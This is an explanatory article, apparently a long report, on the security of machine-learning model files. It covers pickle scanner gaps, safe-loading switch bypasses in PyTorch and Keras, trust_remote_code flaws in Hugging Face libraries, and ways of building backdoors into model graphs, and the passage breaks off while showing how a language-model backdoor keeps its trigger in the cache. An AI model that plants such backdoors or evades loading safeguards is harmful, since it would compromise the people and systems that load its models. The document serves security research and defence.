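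Fickling has had the same problem. PyPI's *Fickling* describes a generic safety check for any pickle and a separate allowlist for machine-learning models. GitLab's *GHSA-5hwf-rc88-82xm* (2026) shows that the generic check includes a denylist and a test for modules from outside Python's standard library. The second test in effect allows the whole standard library, where Liu and colleagues found most of their gadgets. If a dangerous standard module is missing from the denylist, a pickle that imports it can pass both tests.

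Researchers reported gaps of this kind in each of the first three months of 2026. In January, GitLab's *CVE-2026-22609* (2026) reported that the denylist lacked several high-risk modules, and the March advisory found at least three more. A February report described 15 standard modules that got past the check when a pickle used a certain sequence of instructions. According to GCVE's *GHSA-MHC9-48GJ-9GP3* (2026), Fickling's maintainers replied that the analysis worked as intended and added the potentially unsafe modules to the denylist. The February report, as copied in Miggo's *GHSA-mhc9-48gj-9gp3*, had proposed the broader change of no longer trusting the entire standard library and permitting only reviewed modules.

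### What an allowlist has to exclude

Fickling's machine-learning allowlist already works in this stricter way. Trail of Bits set four conditions for including an import:

- It cannot run code or cause other code to run.
- It cannot read or change the attributes or items of an object.
- It cannot import other Python objects or obtain references to them.
- It cannot start another round of deserialisation, even indirectly.

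The toy function `summarise` fails the first condition. The standard-library function that bypassed PickleScan's denylist fails the third, so a reviewer applying the conditions would reject it even without foreseeing the attack.

A list of permitted functions is feasible because most popular models import the same few functions. Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and put the harmless imports on its list. In the company's own test, Fickling then caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The company made the malicious files by adding payloads to clean files. The clean files also came from public Hugging Face repositories, so the 99% figure is a better guide to popular models than to unusual ones.

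Models from specialised libraries cause more trouble for allowlists, because these libraries often save objects of their own classes. Kellas and colleagues found that PyTorch's allowlist blocked at least one model in 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories they sampled. A user can add the missing names to Fickling's list, but then has to judge whether they are safe, as does a user who reads the list of imports on Hugging Face.

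A strict list also gives no protection if the program doesn't consult it. Fickling's static analysis had this bug until mid-2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-14535 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that two checks shared a record meant for imports already reported. The first check added every import to the record, safe or unsafe, and the allowlist check then skipped them all because they were in the record. OSV's *Fickling MLAllowlist analysis pass rendered inoperative by shared mutable state in AnalysisContext.shorten_code()* describes the allowlist check as "dead code for all imports". Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55705 · Trailofbits · Fickling* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and lists all versions before 0.1.12 as affected.

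### A permitted name with different code behind it

Even a strict list that the program does consult approves only names. When a pickle asks for `collections OrderedDict`, Python finds `collections` in its register of loaded modules and takes whatever that module calls `OrderedDict`. Normally this is the harmless dictionary that the list's developers had in mind. If other software has replaced the module, the same name leads to different code, and a scanner cannot detect the change from the pickle.

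One of the three ShadowPickle attacks that Pradhan and colleagues published in July 2026 exploits this weakness. The other two use functions that are unlikely to be on a denylist. All three require the victim to do something before loading the model.

| Attack | What the pickle calls | What the victim must do first |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | A function that can run commands, from a package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages | Install the package and turn off `weights_only` |
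| External module | A function in a code file that comes with the model | Download the code file and turn off `weights_only` |
| Overwritten module | `OrderedDict`, which the attacker has replaced with a version that runs text as code | Install the attacker's package |

The researchers took 1,000 well-liked text-generation models from Hugging Face and made three malicious copies of each, one per attack. They kept a copy only if it loaded without an error and the added code ran. For comparison, they used 3,000 well-liked harmless models. They tested three static scanners, PyTorch's restricted loader, and ModelTracer, a dynamic scanner that looks for suspicious system calls while a model loads. The table shows how many models each one flagged.

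| Tool | PyPI (of 1,000) | External module (of 1,000) | Overwritten module (of 1,000) | Harmless models (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The paper's main result is a 63% evasion rate for the overwritten-module attack, averaged over the five tools, which together flagged 1,860 of 5,000 scans. More than half of those detections came from Fickling, which also flagged 94% of the harmless models, so its warnings do little to distinguish malicious models from harmless ones. Without Fickling, the tools flagged 860 of 4,000 scans, and the evasion rate rises to 78.5%.

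Even the restricted loader's 39 detections were accidental. Pradhan and colleagues found that the loader had not detected the altered class. It flagged those models because the added code happened to attempt a dictionary operation that the loader forbids. When the researchers changed the attack to avoid that operation, the loader detected none of the models. The evasion rate without Fickling would then be about 79.5%, assuming the other tools' results did not change.

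Both averages also depend on which tools the researchers chose to include. PickleScan and ModelScan fail for the same reason, and together they account for 2,000 of the misses. PickleScan missed all 1,000 overwritten-module files, while ModelTracer missed 179.

The researchers also uploaded sample files to Hugging Face. Its version of PickleScan marked the PyPI and external-module samples as suspicious because they imported names not on its allowlist. None of the site's five scanners flagged the overwritten-module sample.

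### Fickling's conflicting false positive rates

Fickling flagged 94% of the harmless models in this study but only 1% of the clean files in Trail of Bits' own test, most likely because the two tests used different parts of the program. Trail of Bits tested the machine-learning allowlist. Pradhan and colleagues ran the general safety analysis, which treats modules from outside the standard library as a warning sign. Almost any PyTorch model refers to PyTorch, which is outside that library. They also used version 0.1.5, one of the versions affected by the bug that disabled the allowlist check.

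A further experiment suggests that Fickling had not recognised the overwritten module either. Pradhan and colleagues added the names that PyTorch permits to Fickling's allowlist to reduce its false alarms. The modified version caught none of the 1,000 overwritten-module files, so the original had probably flagged them because of imports that harmless PyTorch models also contain.

The change reduced false alarms much less. The modified version still flagged 2,374 harmless models, nearly all because of a separate test of how values move through the pickle. It is unclear why that test did not also flag the malicious copies, which the researchers made from similar models.

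### How much the attacker gains from the model file

The overwritten-module attack requires the victim to install a package written by the attacker. Importing a Python package can run any code in it, so once the victim installs and uses the package, the attacker can generally run commands without a model file.

The attack also requires more access than an untrusted uploader normally has, because the victim's copy of Python must already have been altered when the model loads. PyTorch's loader permits `OrderedDict` because its developers know what the real class does. The installed package changes what that name refers to, and no list of names can prevent that. Most of this failure therefore occurs at the installation step, not in the loader. ShadowPickle does bypass `weights_only`, but only on a computer where the victim has already installed the attacker's code.

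The model file does make the attack harder to notice. The altered class behaves normally until a pickle passes it a string, and the pickle imports only permitted names. Someone who examined only the model would find an odd string but no forbidden function. They would be more likely to spot the attack by examining the package, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason to replace a standard Python class with one that runs text as code.

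Victims might also not find the installation step strange, because model publishers sometimes include a `requirements.txt` file that lists packages to install, and users often install them all with one command. Such files are uncommon, at least among popular language models. Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, or about 1%.

A model file could once have installed the package itself. Sonatype reported that PickleScan before version 0.0.21 did not treat Python's package installer as unsafe, so a pickle could call it to download a malicious package and still pass the scan. The attacker would then not have to persuade anyone to install it. However, a pickle that can call the installer is already running the attacker's commands, so the attacker would have little need for an altered `OrderedDict`.

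The other two attacks are better evidence about denylists. Anyone could find the packages used in the PyPI attack by searching the index for "execute", and victims have less reason to distrust a public package than one made for the attack. PickleScan and ModelScan missed all 2,000 files from these two attacks because the function names were not on their lists, the same weakness that gadgets exploit. The restricted loader stopped all 2,000, so these attacks work only on victims who have turned it off, as some legitimate publishers ask their users to do.

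Pradhan and colleagues also wrote a patch for the overwritten-module attack. Before loading a model, the patched PyTorch loader checks whether a permitted standard module comes from the folder where Python keeps third-party packages. If it does, something has replaced the original. The patched loader caught all 1,000 files and raised no additional false alarms. The check should work well against this method, but a malicious package that can replace part of Python could in principle also interfere with the loader. The researchers planned to disclose the attacks and their proposed defences to Hugging Face, PyTorch and Trail of Bits.

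### Older attacks tested again

The same study ran the five tools on attacks that other researchers had published. These included 57 of the gadget files from Liu and colleagues and five "stacked" pickles, in which several pickles follow one another and the harmful one is not the first. It also ran them on 85 malicious models from MalHug, a collection that an earlier team had assembled by scanning Hugging Face. The table shows how many files each tool caught.

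| Tool | Gadget files (of 57) | Stacked pickles (of 5) | Malicious models from Hugging Face (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 7 | 5 | 84 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| Fickling | 57 | 5 | 85 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 57 | 5 | 85 |
| ModelTracer | 45 | 5 | 63 |

The paper appeared in July 2026 but tested the versions that were current when the study began. For PickleScan that was 0.0.32, and PyPI has since listed version 1.0.4, which has a longer denylist. The newer version may well catch more than seven of the gadgets, because Liu and colleagues have published them and PickleScan's developers can add their names to the list. Adding names would not help against a gadget that nobody has reported.

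The last column is the best argument for keeping denylists. Both denylist scanners caught 84 of the 85 malicious models, because people who upload malware to Hugging Face have mostly used the best-known dangerous functions. A denylist stops these files and takes little compute to run. However, the result probably overstates how well the two scanners work. MalHug contains only models that its creators' detector found, so it might be missing malicious models that used obscure gadgets.

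The restricted loader blocked all 57 gadget files without any information about gadgets, because the functions they call are not on its list. It rejected only 54 of the 3,000 harmless models (1.8%), compared with 15.4% of repositories in the study by Kellas and colleagues. The samples probably explain much of the difference. Pradhan and colleagues used text-generation models that Hugging Face's scanners had already passed, while Kellas and colleagues studied repositories that offered only pickle files, including models from specialised libraries with their own classes.

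## Safe-loading switches and how they have been bypassed

A scanner reads a model file but a different program loads it, and the two programs can interpret the same bytes differently. A restricted loader avoids this mismatch because it checks the file as it loads it, applying its rule whenever an instruction refers to a function. If the loader can't find a function's name in the stream, it can't call that function either.

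Safe loading also blocks most of the corrupted streams and odd archives that got past PickleScan. If a stream is corrupted after a forbidden call, the loader stops at the forbidden name, before it reaches the corrupted part. If the loader cannot open an archive, the load fails with an error. Attackers therefore need a flaw in the loader itself or a victim who has turned the switch off.

### How `weights_only` works

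PyTorch added its switch, `weights_only`, in version 1.13, in November 2022. It was off by default, according to the note that accompanied the change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*. Since version 2.6, it has been on unless the caller turns it off or supplies a different pickle module.

When the switch is on, PyTorch reads the file with its own unpickler, which its developers based on the one in Python's standard library. The table compares the two unpicklers, using the imaginary `toolbox` library again.

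| Instruction | Ordinary loader | Loader with `weights_only` on |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL collections OrderedDict` | Imports the module and fetches the class | Finds the name on its list and fetches the class |
| `GLOBAL toolbox summarise` | Imports the module and fetches the function | Stops with an error, without importing anything |
| `REDUCE` | Calls whatever function is on the stack | Calls only permitted functions and classes |
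| `BUILD`, on an object of an unlisted class | Sets the object's attributes | Stops with an error |

The list covers what a state dict needs: numbers, text, lists, dictionaries, and PyTorch tensors, parameters and storage objects. The ban on imports blocks code that runs when a module is imported, and the restriction on `BUILD` makes delayed attacks harder.

Users can add names to the list, and PyTorch provides a function that reports which names in a file are missing from it. The function disassembles the stream without running it, so it misses classes that the stream creates during loading, such as some of NumPy's number types. The same gap in a scanner could let a malicious file pass, but PyTorch's loader makes its own check, so a user who adds only the reported names gets another error on the next try.

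PyTorch now warns in its documentation that the switch does not prevent denial of service, such as a file that exhausts the computer's memory. A file might also corrupt memory during loading, or produce a tensor that corrupts memory later, when the user's program uses it. The documentation for version 2.6 did not include these warnings. PyTorch added them in October 2025, six months after it disclosed a much more direct failure.

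### Code execution with the switch on

In April 2025, PyTorch disclosed that a malicious file could run code even if the victim had set `weights_only=True`. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists all versions up to 2.5.1 as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), credits the researcher Ji'an Zhou and does not explain the mechanism. According to the advisory, PyTorch's documentation described loading with the switch on as safe, and people used the setting for that reason.

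Version 2.6.0 was also the first to turn the switch on by default. Users of earlier versions had no protection by default, and turning the switch on still left them exposed to this flaw.

The developers of vLLM, a program for serving language models, had relied on the switch to fix a code-execution flaw, passing `weights_only=True` to PyTorch. According to Corgea's entry on the flaw, CVE-2025-24357, the fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0.

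Ji'an Zhou also received credit for a second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which PyTorch disclosed in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes two missing checks:

- `SETITEM`, the opcode that stores an entry in a dictionary, also worked on objects that were not dictionaries.
- The loader did not make sure that a block of numbers was as long as the pickle claimed.

Suppose a pickle describes a block of 1,000 numbers, but the archive contains only ten. A program that relies on the stated length may read or write memory that belongs to something else. This attack doesn't need any forbidden names, so a stricter list of names would not help.

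OSV rates this flaw 8.8. Memory corruption can "potentially" lead to code execution, but turning corrupted memory into a working attack is usually harder than naming a function for the loader to call. PyTorch 2.10.0 contains the fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as still vulnerable. One release had version 2.6.0, which includes the 2025 fix but not the 2026 one, and the other had 1.13.1, which includes neither.

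An attacker can exploit either flaw just by getting the victim to load the file. But ShadowPickle's attack on the switch requires the attacker's package to be on the victim's computer already.

### Why libraries turn the switch off

Many legitimate models use functions that are not on PyTorch's list. In Kellas and colleagues' sample, the repositories with models that the switch blocks had 79.6 million downloads a month. Only 36 unlisted names caused all of these failures, and many came from well-known libraries, including NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

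When `torch.load` rejects a name that isn't on its allowlist, the error message suggests either setting `weights_only` to `False` or adding the name to the list, but only if the user trusts the source. PyTorch's documentation recommends setting `weights_only` to `False` for old files that contain a whole module.

Some libraries turn the switch off for their users. Flair, a text-analysis library, saves models that use unlisted names, so its loading function calls PyTorch with the switch off. Someone who follows the instructions for a Flair model never sees the setting. Kellas and colleagues attribute such decisions to convenience and to pressure from users who want their models to load.

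These users have to rely on scanners and their own judgement. Hugging Face's scanner marks some imports in a popular flair model as suspicious. The researchers concluded that the model was harmless only after going through its operations by hand and reading flair's source code. Few users would do this for even one model.

Users can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to turn the switch on for every call to `torch.load`, including calls inside other libraries. The flair model would then fail to load unless the user also added the missing names. A second variable turns the switch off wherever the calling program has not set it explicitly. If an administrator sets that variable to make one old model work, other programs in the same environment may lose their protection.

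### Keras's `safe_mode`: a case study in patching

A Keras file is a ZIP archive, and its main entry, `config.json`, lists the model's layers and their settings. Most layers need only a class name and a few values, but a Lambda layer can contain a Python function written by the model's developer. Keras saves the function as bytecode, the compiled form that Python runs.

The first entry in the table below, CVE-2024-3660, concerns this bytecode. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, explains in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) that Keras before version 2.13 had no check to block code included in a model. Google did not consider this a vulnerability, because TensorFlow's documentation already warned that using an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. CERT/CC published a CVE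 entry anyway, to prompt users to upgrade. Keras 2.13 had already introduced `safe_mode`, which is on by default and rejects `.keras` files that contain a Lambda layer's bytecode.

Researchers have since found several ways around it.

| Flaw | Assumption that failed | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3660 | A warning in the documentation is enough | Before 2.13 | `safe_mode` rejects embedded bytecode in `.keras` files |
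| CVE-2025-1550 | Harmful code has to be inside the file | 3.0.0 to 3.8.0 | 3.9 allows functions only from Keras's own packages |
| CVE-2025-8747 | Keras's own functions are harmless | 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 | 3.11.0 restricts which Keras objects a file can use |
| CVE-2025-9905 | The switch need not cover the old format | 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 | 3.11.3 applies the switch to `.h5` files |
| CVE-2026-12481 | An unset switch can count as off | Before 3.12.3, and 3.13.0 to 3.14.1 | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 block the bytecode when the switch is unset |

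CVE-2025-1550 was possible because `config.json` could refer to a function by name, much as a pickle does. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) found that Keras imported whatever module the file named. If the name referred to an ordinary function, Keras treated the function as a layer without further checks. Keras connects a model's layers while loading it, passing values from one to the next, so the function ran before the victim had used the model.

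JFrog's researchers and Peng Zhou independently reported the same flaw. *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) explains that JFrog's version of the attack had to pass a tensor as the function's first argument. That ruled out many functions, but the researchers found one that worked.

Sources disagree on whether version 3.8.0 is affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, excludes it from the affected versions. Both research teams place the fix in 3.9, so users should treat 3.8.0 as vulnerable.

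The fix allowed functions from four packages in the Keras family. Eight days after version 3.9 came out, JFrog pointed out that these packages also contain dangerous functions, including one that downloads a file from any address to any folder. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), published that August as CVE-2025-8747, warns that an attacker could overwrite files on the victim's computer and, in many cases, then run code.

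Digregorio and colleagues went further with a model that called one of Keras's internal functions to turn `safe_mode` off. It then loaded a second model with no restrictions, although the user had left `safe_mode` on. This attack has its own identifier, CVE-2025-9906. Keras responded to both reports by allowing only objects of a class designed for saving in models and blocking several internal functions by name.

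To exploit CVE-2025-9905, an attacker only had to put malicious code in a model file that used Keras's older `.h5` format. Keras still reads these files, but its loading function never passed the `safe_mode` setting to the code that handles them. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-123* (2025) confirms that embedded code ran even with the switch on. CERT/CC had written in 2024 that the check did not cover `.h5` files, and the documentation also described the switch as applying only to the newer format. But a user who loaded an `.h5` file with `safe_mode=True` got no warning that the setting had no effect.

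Google's security team at first declined to fix the flaw, telling the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". It added that the Keras team might disagree, and the Keras team did fix it. The developers continue to repair safe_mode, but Google's security team advises against relying on it.

CVE-2026-12481, disclosed in July 2026, came from a single line of logic in Keras. The switch can be `True`, `False` or `None`, Python's value for "not set". Keras blocked embedded bytecode only if the value counted as true, and Python treats `None` as false, so a switch set to `None` did not block it. Corgea's *CVE-2026-12481* shows that version 3.15.0 fixed this by blocking the bytecode unless the value is explicitly `False`.

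The fault affected programs that rebuilt or copied layers directly, outside the part of Keras that tracks the setting. Corgea found the faulty line in versions 3.14.0 and 3.14.1. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) gives the wider range of versions shown in the table and lists a fix for the older 3.12 series.

The repairs made attacks harder. In early 2025, a file could call almost any function on the victim's computer, but by the end of that summer it was limited to a particular class of Keras object. Anyone who relied on the switch in the meantime had less protection than its name implied. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that security claims in names and documentation strongly influence how safe users feel. They also found that Hugging Face's scanners did not detect files exploiting the flaws the team had discovered, so attackers could distribute such files there.

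### Consent to run a repository's code

Unlike the other two switches, `trust_remote_code` is set to `True` when a user agrees to run Python code from the model's repository. Some models need this code because no installed library contains it, for example when their developers have invented a new kind of layer. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs. One of its examples is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known language model whose repository includes a Python file that defines its configuration.

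Once the user agrees, the code runs with the same privileges as any other program the user starts, and no list of permitted functions restricts it. Storing the weights as safetensors makes no difference, because the code is in a separate file. Asking for consent therefore protects only users who read the code or have good reason to trust its publisher. Siddiq and colleagues studied more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what running remote code involves.

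The switch is off by default, and while it is off, the library should not run any code from the repository. In 2026, researchers disclosed several cases in which Hugging Face's libraries ran such code anyway.

### Three flaws in Diffusers

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) described three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. All three had the same cause. The library first downloaded a repository and checked it for custom code. It then read the configuration again from the downloaded copy, worked out which code to use and ran it without repeating the check. Any custom code that the first check missed could therefore run without the user's consent.

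CVE-2026-44827, rated 8.8, occurred when the user did not name a custom code file, which left the setting as `None`. The second step converted this value to text and looked for a file called `None.py`, which the first step did not treat as custom code. A repository containing that file could run code on the computer of anyone who loaded the model, even though its configuration looked normal.

CVE-2026-45804, rated 7.5, was a race condition in Diffusers. The library fetched and checked the configuration, then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request. If the publisher changed the repository between the two requests, the library ran code it had not checked. The gap was about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only if the files were not already stored on the victim's computer.

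An attacker could not aim this at a particular person, but could change a popular repository repeatedly and wait for someone to download it during the gap. If a repository gets 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, about 0.035 of them would fall in the gap per change on average, or one victim for every 29 changes. That many changes might well attract attention, so the lower rating seems right.

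The third entry, CVE-2026-44513, covers three related cases:

- The user loaded a model from one repository and its custom code from another, and the library checked the files of the first only.
- The user loaded a model from a local folder and its custom code from the hub. Nothing needed downloading for the model itself, so the check never ran.
- The user loaded a local copy of a model whose configuration pointed to a code file in the same folder, and again the check never ran.

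Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* explains that the developers put the check inside the download function instead of at the point where the library loads code. The first two cases are less serious than the 8.8 rating suggests, since the user had to name the attacker's repository as the source of the code. The third is more likely to trick people, because a careful user might download a model to inspect it before loading it.

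Hugging Face had fixed all three flaws by the time Zaban and Shani published their account. Diffusers 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026, performs the check at the point where it loads the code.

### Flaws in Transformers

Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, has had similar problems. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) describes a configuration field, intended for internal use, that could hold the name of another repository. The library downloaded and ran code from that repository regardless of the user's `trust_remote_code` setting. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw. OSV lists all earlier versions as affected, but Tarre's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) gives a range that starts at 4.56.0.

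Zaban and Shani also found a weakness that affects users who have given consent. Some loading routes in Transformers fetch the configuration from one version of a repository and then, a moment later, fetch the code from the newest version. A publisher could show harmless code to anyone who inspects the repository and briefly replace it with malicious code. The library prints a warning that the file has changed but runs the new code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, and users can avoid it by specifying an exact version of the code.

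A less serious fault became public in September 2026. CERT/CC reported in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (VU#456290, 2026) that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of the library saved one type of code file from a repository before asking the user for permission. If the user refused, the library did not run the file but left it on the disk.

CERT/CC warns that when several model loads share a cache, a later load that the user trusts might pick up the leftover file. That would require a further mistake or an unusual setup, so this flaw is much less serious than one that runs code immediately. Hugging Face had not released a patch or a statement when CERT/CC published its note. CERT/CC advised users not to load custom generation code from untrusted repositories and to check or clear the cache periodically.

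### Faults that recur

Old formats can be left unprotected because developers write a new check for the format they currently recommend. Keras took more than a year to extend its switch to `.h5` files after CERT/CC had described the gap. A file in a new format can also load a model stored in an old one. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-1462* describes a type of layer in Keras 3.13.0 that loads a model in TensorFlow's SavedModel format, even with `safe_mode` on. TensorFlow's developers describe that format as insecure for untrusted models. OffSeq's entry did not list a confirmed fix. If a library can't apply its check to an old format, it could refuse to open such files while the switch is on, so that the user knows the protection is missing.

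Defaults fail when a program has no clear rule for an unset value. Python treats `None` as false in a condition and turns it into the word "None" in a file name. The first behaviour disabled the check in Keras, and the second produced the unexpected file name in Diffusers. Tests can easily miss both, because they tend to try a safety switch only "on" and "off".

Trusted helpers are functions that a library's developers wrote for their own use, without expecting the arguments to come from a hostile file. Keras 3.9 approved a whole package, which approved every helper in it. The most damaging helpers let a file change the safe-loading switch itself. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946* (2026) reports that in Transformers 5.2.0, the code for LightGlue, one of the supported model types, read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration file. It used that value in place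 of the user's `False`, so the model's publisher could give consent on the user's behalf.

Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, asks users to approve any unfamiliar types before it loads a file. Digregorio and colleagues found that, for one kind of entry, Skops checked a module name and a function name together, but then ignored the module name and always loaded the function from one fixed module. An attacker could therefore make a file that showed users a harmless-looking name to approve but ran a different function. Skops 0.12.0 fixed this by rejecting such entries unless they name the module that the loader will use.

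## How a backdoor is built into a model's computational graph

Attacks on pickle and Keras files mostly try to run an attacker's code on the victim's computer. A graph backdoor instead adds operations to the model that change its answers without harming the computer. The victim's own software carries out these operations as part of each prediction.

Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200*, an entry in the security company's catalogue of threats to models, explains that an ONNX graph consists of predefined operations. A file built only from these can't call arbitrary functions the way a pickle can. It can still compare two numbers, choose between two values and add numbers, because ordinary models need to do all three. For example, ReLU, one of the most common layers in neural networks, compares each number with zero and keeps the larger.

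An attacker can use a comparison to detect the trigger, then a selection or an addition to change the answer. A scanner that banned these operations would reject nearly every model, and a safe-loading switch doesn't block them. Some TensorFlow operations can read and write files, but a graph backdoor needs only arithmetic.

### The first backdoors in an architecture

Early research on backdoors focused on the weights. In BadNets, an attack from 2017, the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and mislabels them, so the model learns to respond to the pattern. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues asked whether an attacker could hide a backdoor in the arrangement of the layers instead.

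They had in mind a victim who copies a model's design from an open-source project, discards the attacker's weights and trains new ones. Developers often copy designs in this way. Several versions of even standard networks are in circulation, with small differences that are probably innocent, so one more odd branch might not attract attention. The attacker's difficulty is that nobody yet knows what weights the finished model will have. Bober-Irizar and colleagues concluded that a backdoor in the architecture has three requirements:

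- **A direct path from input to output.** The path must contain no trainable numbers, because training could adjust them to cancel the backdoor.
- **A detector that works with any weights.** It has to recognise the trigger using fixed operations.
- **Asymmetric components, if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.** The added branch must affect some answers differently from others.

The backdoor was an extra branch in an image classifier. The branch read the original image and, if the trigger was present, added large numbers to an intermediate layer, which caused the later layers to produce a wrong answer. Otherwise, it produced roughly zero and left the rest of the network undisturbed.

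The first version responded to a small block of white pixels. Ordinary photographs also contain white patches, and if the branch activates often during training, the network can learn to compensate for it. So the researchers changed the trigger to a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard, which required the detector to find black and white pixels close together.

They compared this backdoor with two that attackers put in the weights, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories.

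| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Weights edited by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Backdoor in the architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Random guessing among ten categories would score 10%, so the trigger made the model useless. These results are best cases, because the researchers trained 50 models for each attack and reported the most effective one. BadNets did just as well in this test. The advantage of putting a backdoor in the architecture is that it can survive retraining.

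The branch met the first two requirements but not the third, so the attacker could make the model give a wrong answer but couldn't choose which one. The researchers also modified an algorithm that designs networks automatically, to see whether it would discover backdoors by itself. It found designs that reacted to a trigger, but the effect was too small to change many predictions.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov et al., 2025) describes the original design as relatively weak and limited to checkerboard triggers in small image networks. It credits *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov et al., 2024) with a method for producing architectural backdoors of any kind.

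### The trigger formula

A simple graph backdoor can be written as

`y' = f(x) + t(x)c`

`x` is the input, `f(x)` is the original model's output and `y'` is the altered model's output. The detector `t(x)` equals 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and `c` is a fixed list of numbers that the attacker chooses.

Suppose a model gives each image three scores, for cat, dog and fox, and outputs the label with the highest score. The attacker sets `c` to (0, 0, 10) and uses a small mark in one corner of the image as the trigger. Assume the mark is too small to affect the original model's scores.

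| Input | `t(x)` | `f(x)` | `t(x)c` | `y'` | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a dog | 0 | (2, 5, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 5, 1) | dog |
| The same photograph with the mark | 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (0, 0, 10) | (2, 5, 11) | fox |

The score for "fox" has to rise by more than 4 to overtake "dog". An attacker would choose a number much larger than any gap the model is likely to produce, so that the trigger works on every image.

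A targeted attack must add more to one score than to the others. If `c` were (10, 10, 10) in the example, the scores with the mark would be (12, 15, 11) and the answer would still be "dog". Bober-Irizar and colleagues added their numbers at an intermediate layer, before weights that the victim would train from scratch, so they could not predict which answer would win. An attacker who edits a finished model knows which score belongs to which answer and can choose which one to raise.

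Some backdoors replace the output instead of adding a fixed amount to it. The same formula covers them if `c` can vary with the input. To replace `f(x)` with another output `g(x)`, the attacker needs `c = g(x) − f(x)`. When `t(x)` is 1, the `f(x)` terms cancel and leave `g(x)`.

When `t(x)` is 0, the altered model's output is identical to the original's. Both models therefore have the same accuracy in a test on ordinary data, unless the data contain the trigger.

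### ShadowLogic and image models

In October 2024, the AI security company HiddenLayer published a set of graph backdoors called ShadowLogic. Its researchers edited the graphs of trained models, so they needed no training data and did not have to change the weights. The method was only partly new, though HiddenLayer called it novel. Bober-Irizar and colleagues had already cited a 2021 attack in which Li and colleagues inserted a payload into a compiled network. HiddenLayer's contribution was to show that the idea works on popular models in ONNX format.

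The first target was ResNet, an image classifier with 1,000 categories. The trigger was a red square in the top left corner, and the attacker's chosen output was "tench", a type of fish. HiddenLayer listed results for eleven pictures, each with and without the square. The original model gave the same label to both versions of every picture. The altered model gave the same labels as the original to the pictures without the square, and labeled all eleven pictures with the square "tench".

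Eleven pictures are enough to show that the backdoor works, but too few to tell how often it would activate by accident. The detector responded to a pure red pixel anywhere in the image, so the model might also have classified a photograph of a bright red object as a tench. HiddenLayer said it used an obvious trigger for clarity and that an attacker could choose one too faint for people to notice.

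Another version of the ResNet backdoor changed every answer of "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian". The trigger was the model's own answer, so the attacker did not have to alter any pictures. But anyone who tests the model on German shepherds will see that something is wrong.

HiddenLayer also altered YOLO, a model that finds objects in images and video and is common in smart cameras. When the model detected a person and a cup in the same scene, the added operations removed the person from its results. An attacker could activate this backdoor by holding a cup in front of the camera, without any access to the video. HiddenLayer reported no loss of performance and showed the effect in a recording, but published no measurements.

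*Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) later applied ShadowLogic to a network that identifies people. When the backdoor was triggered, the network failed to recognise one particular person.

### Why a language model needs memory between tokens

An image classifier runs its graph once per picture, while a language model runs its graph once for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. The first run processes the whole prompt and produces one token. Each later run takes the previous token and a cache of values saved from earlier runs, and produces the next token. With the cache, the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time.

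An attacker may want a trigger phrase in the prompt to affect the whole reply, but the graph receives the prompt's tokens only on the first run. Küchler and colleagues point out that the graph itself keeps nothing between runs, so any information needed later must be output and then passed back in as an input. The cache already passes between runs this way, so a backdoor can store a marker in it to record that the trigger has appeared.

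Suppose the attacker wants the trigger to produce the reply "I like tea".

| Run | What the graph receives | Marker in the cache | Token produced |
|---|---|---|---|
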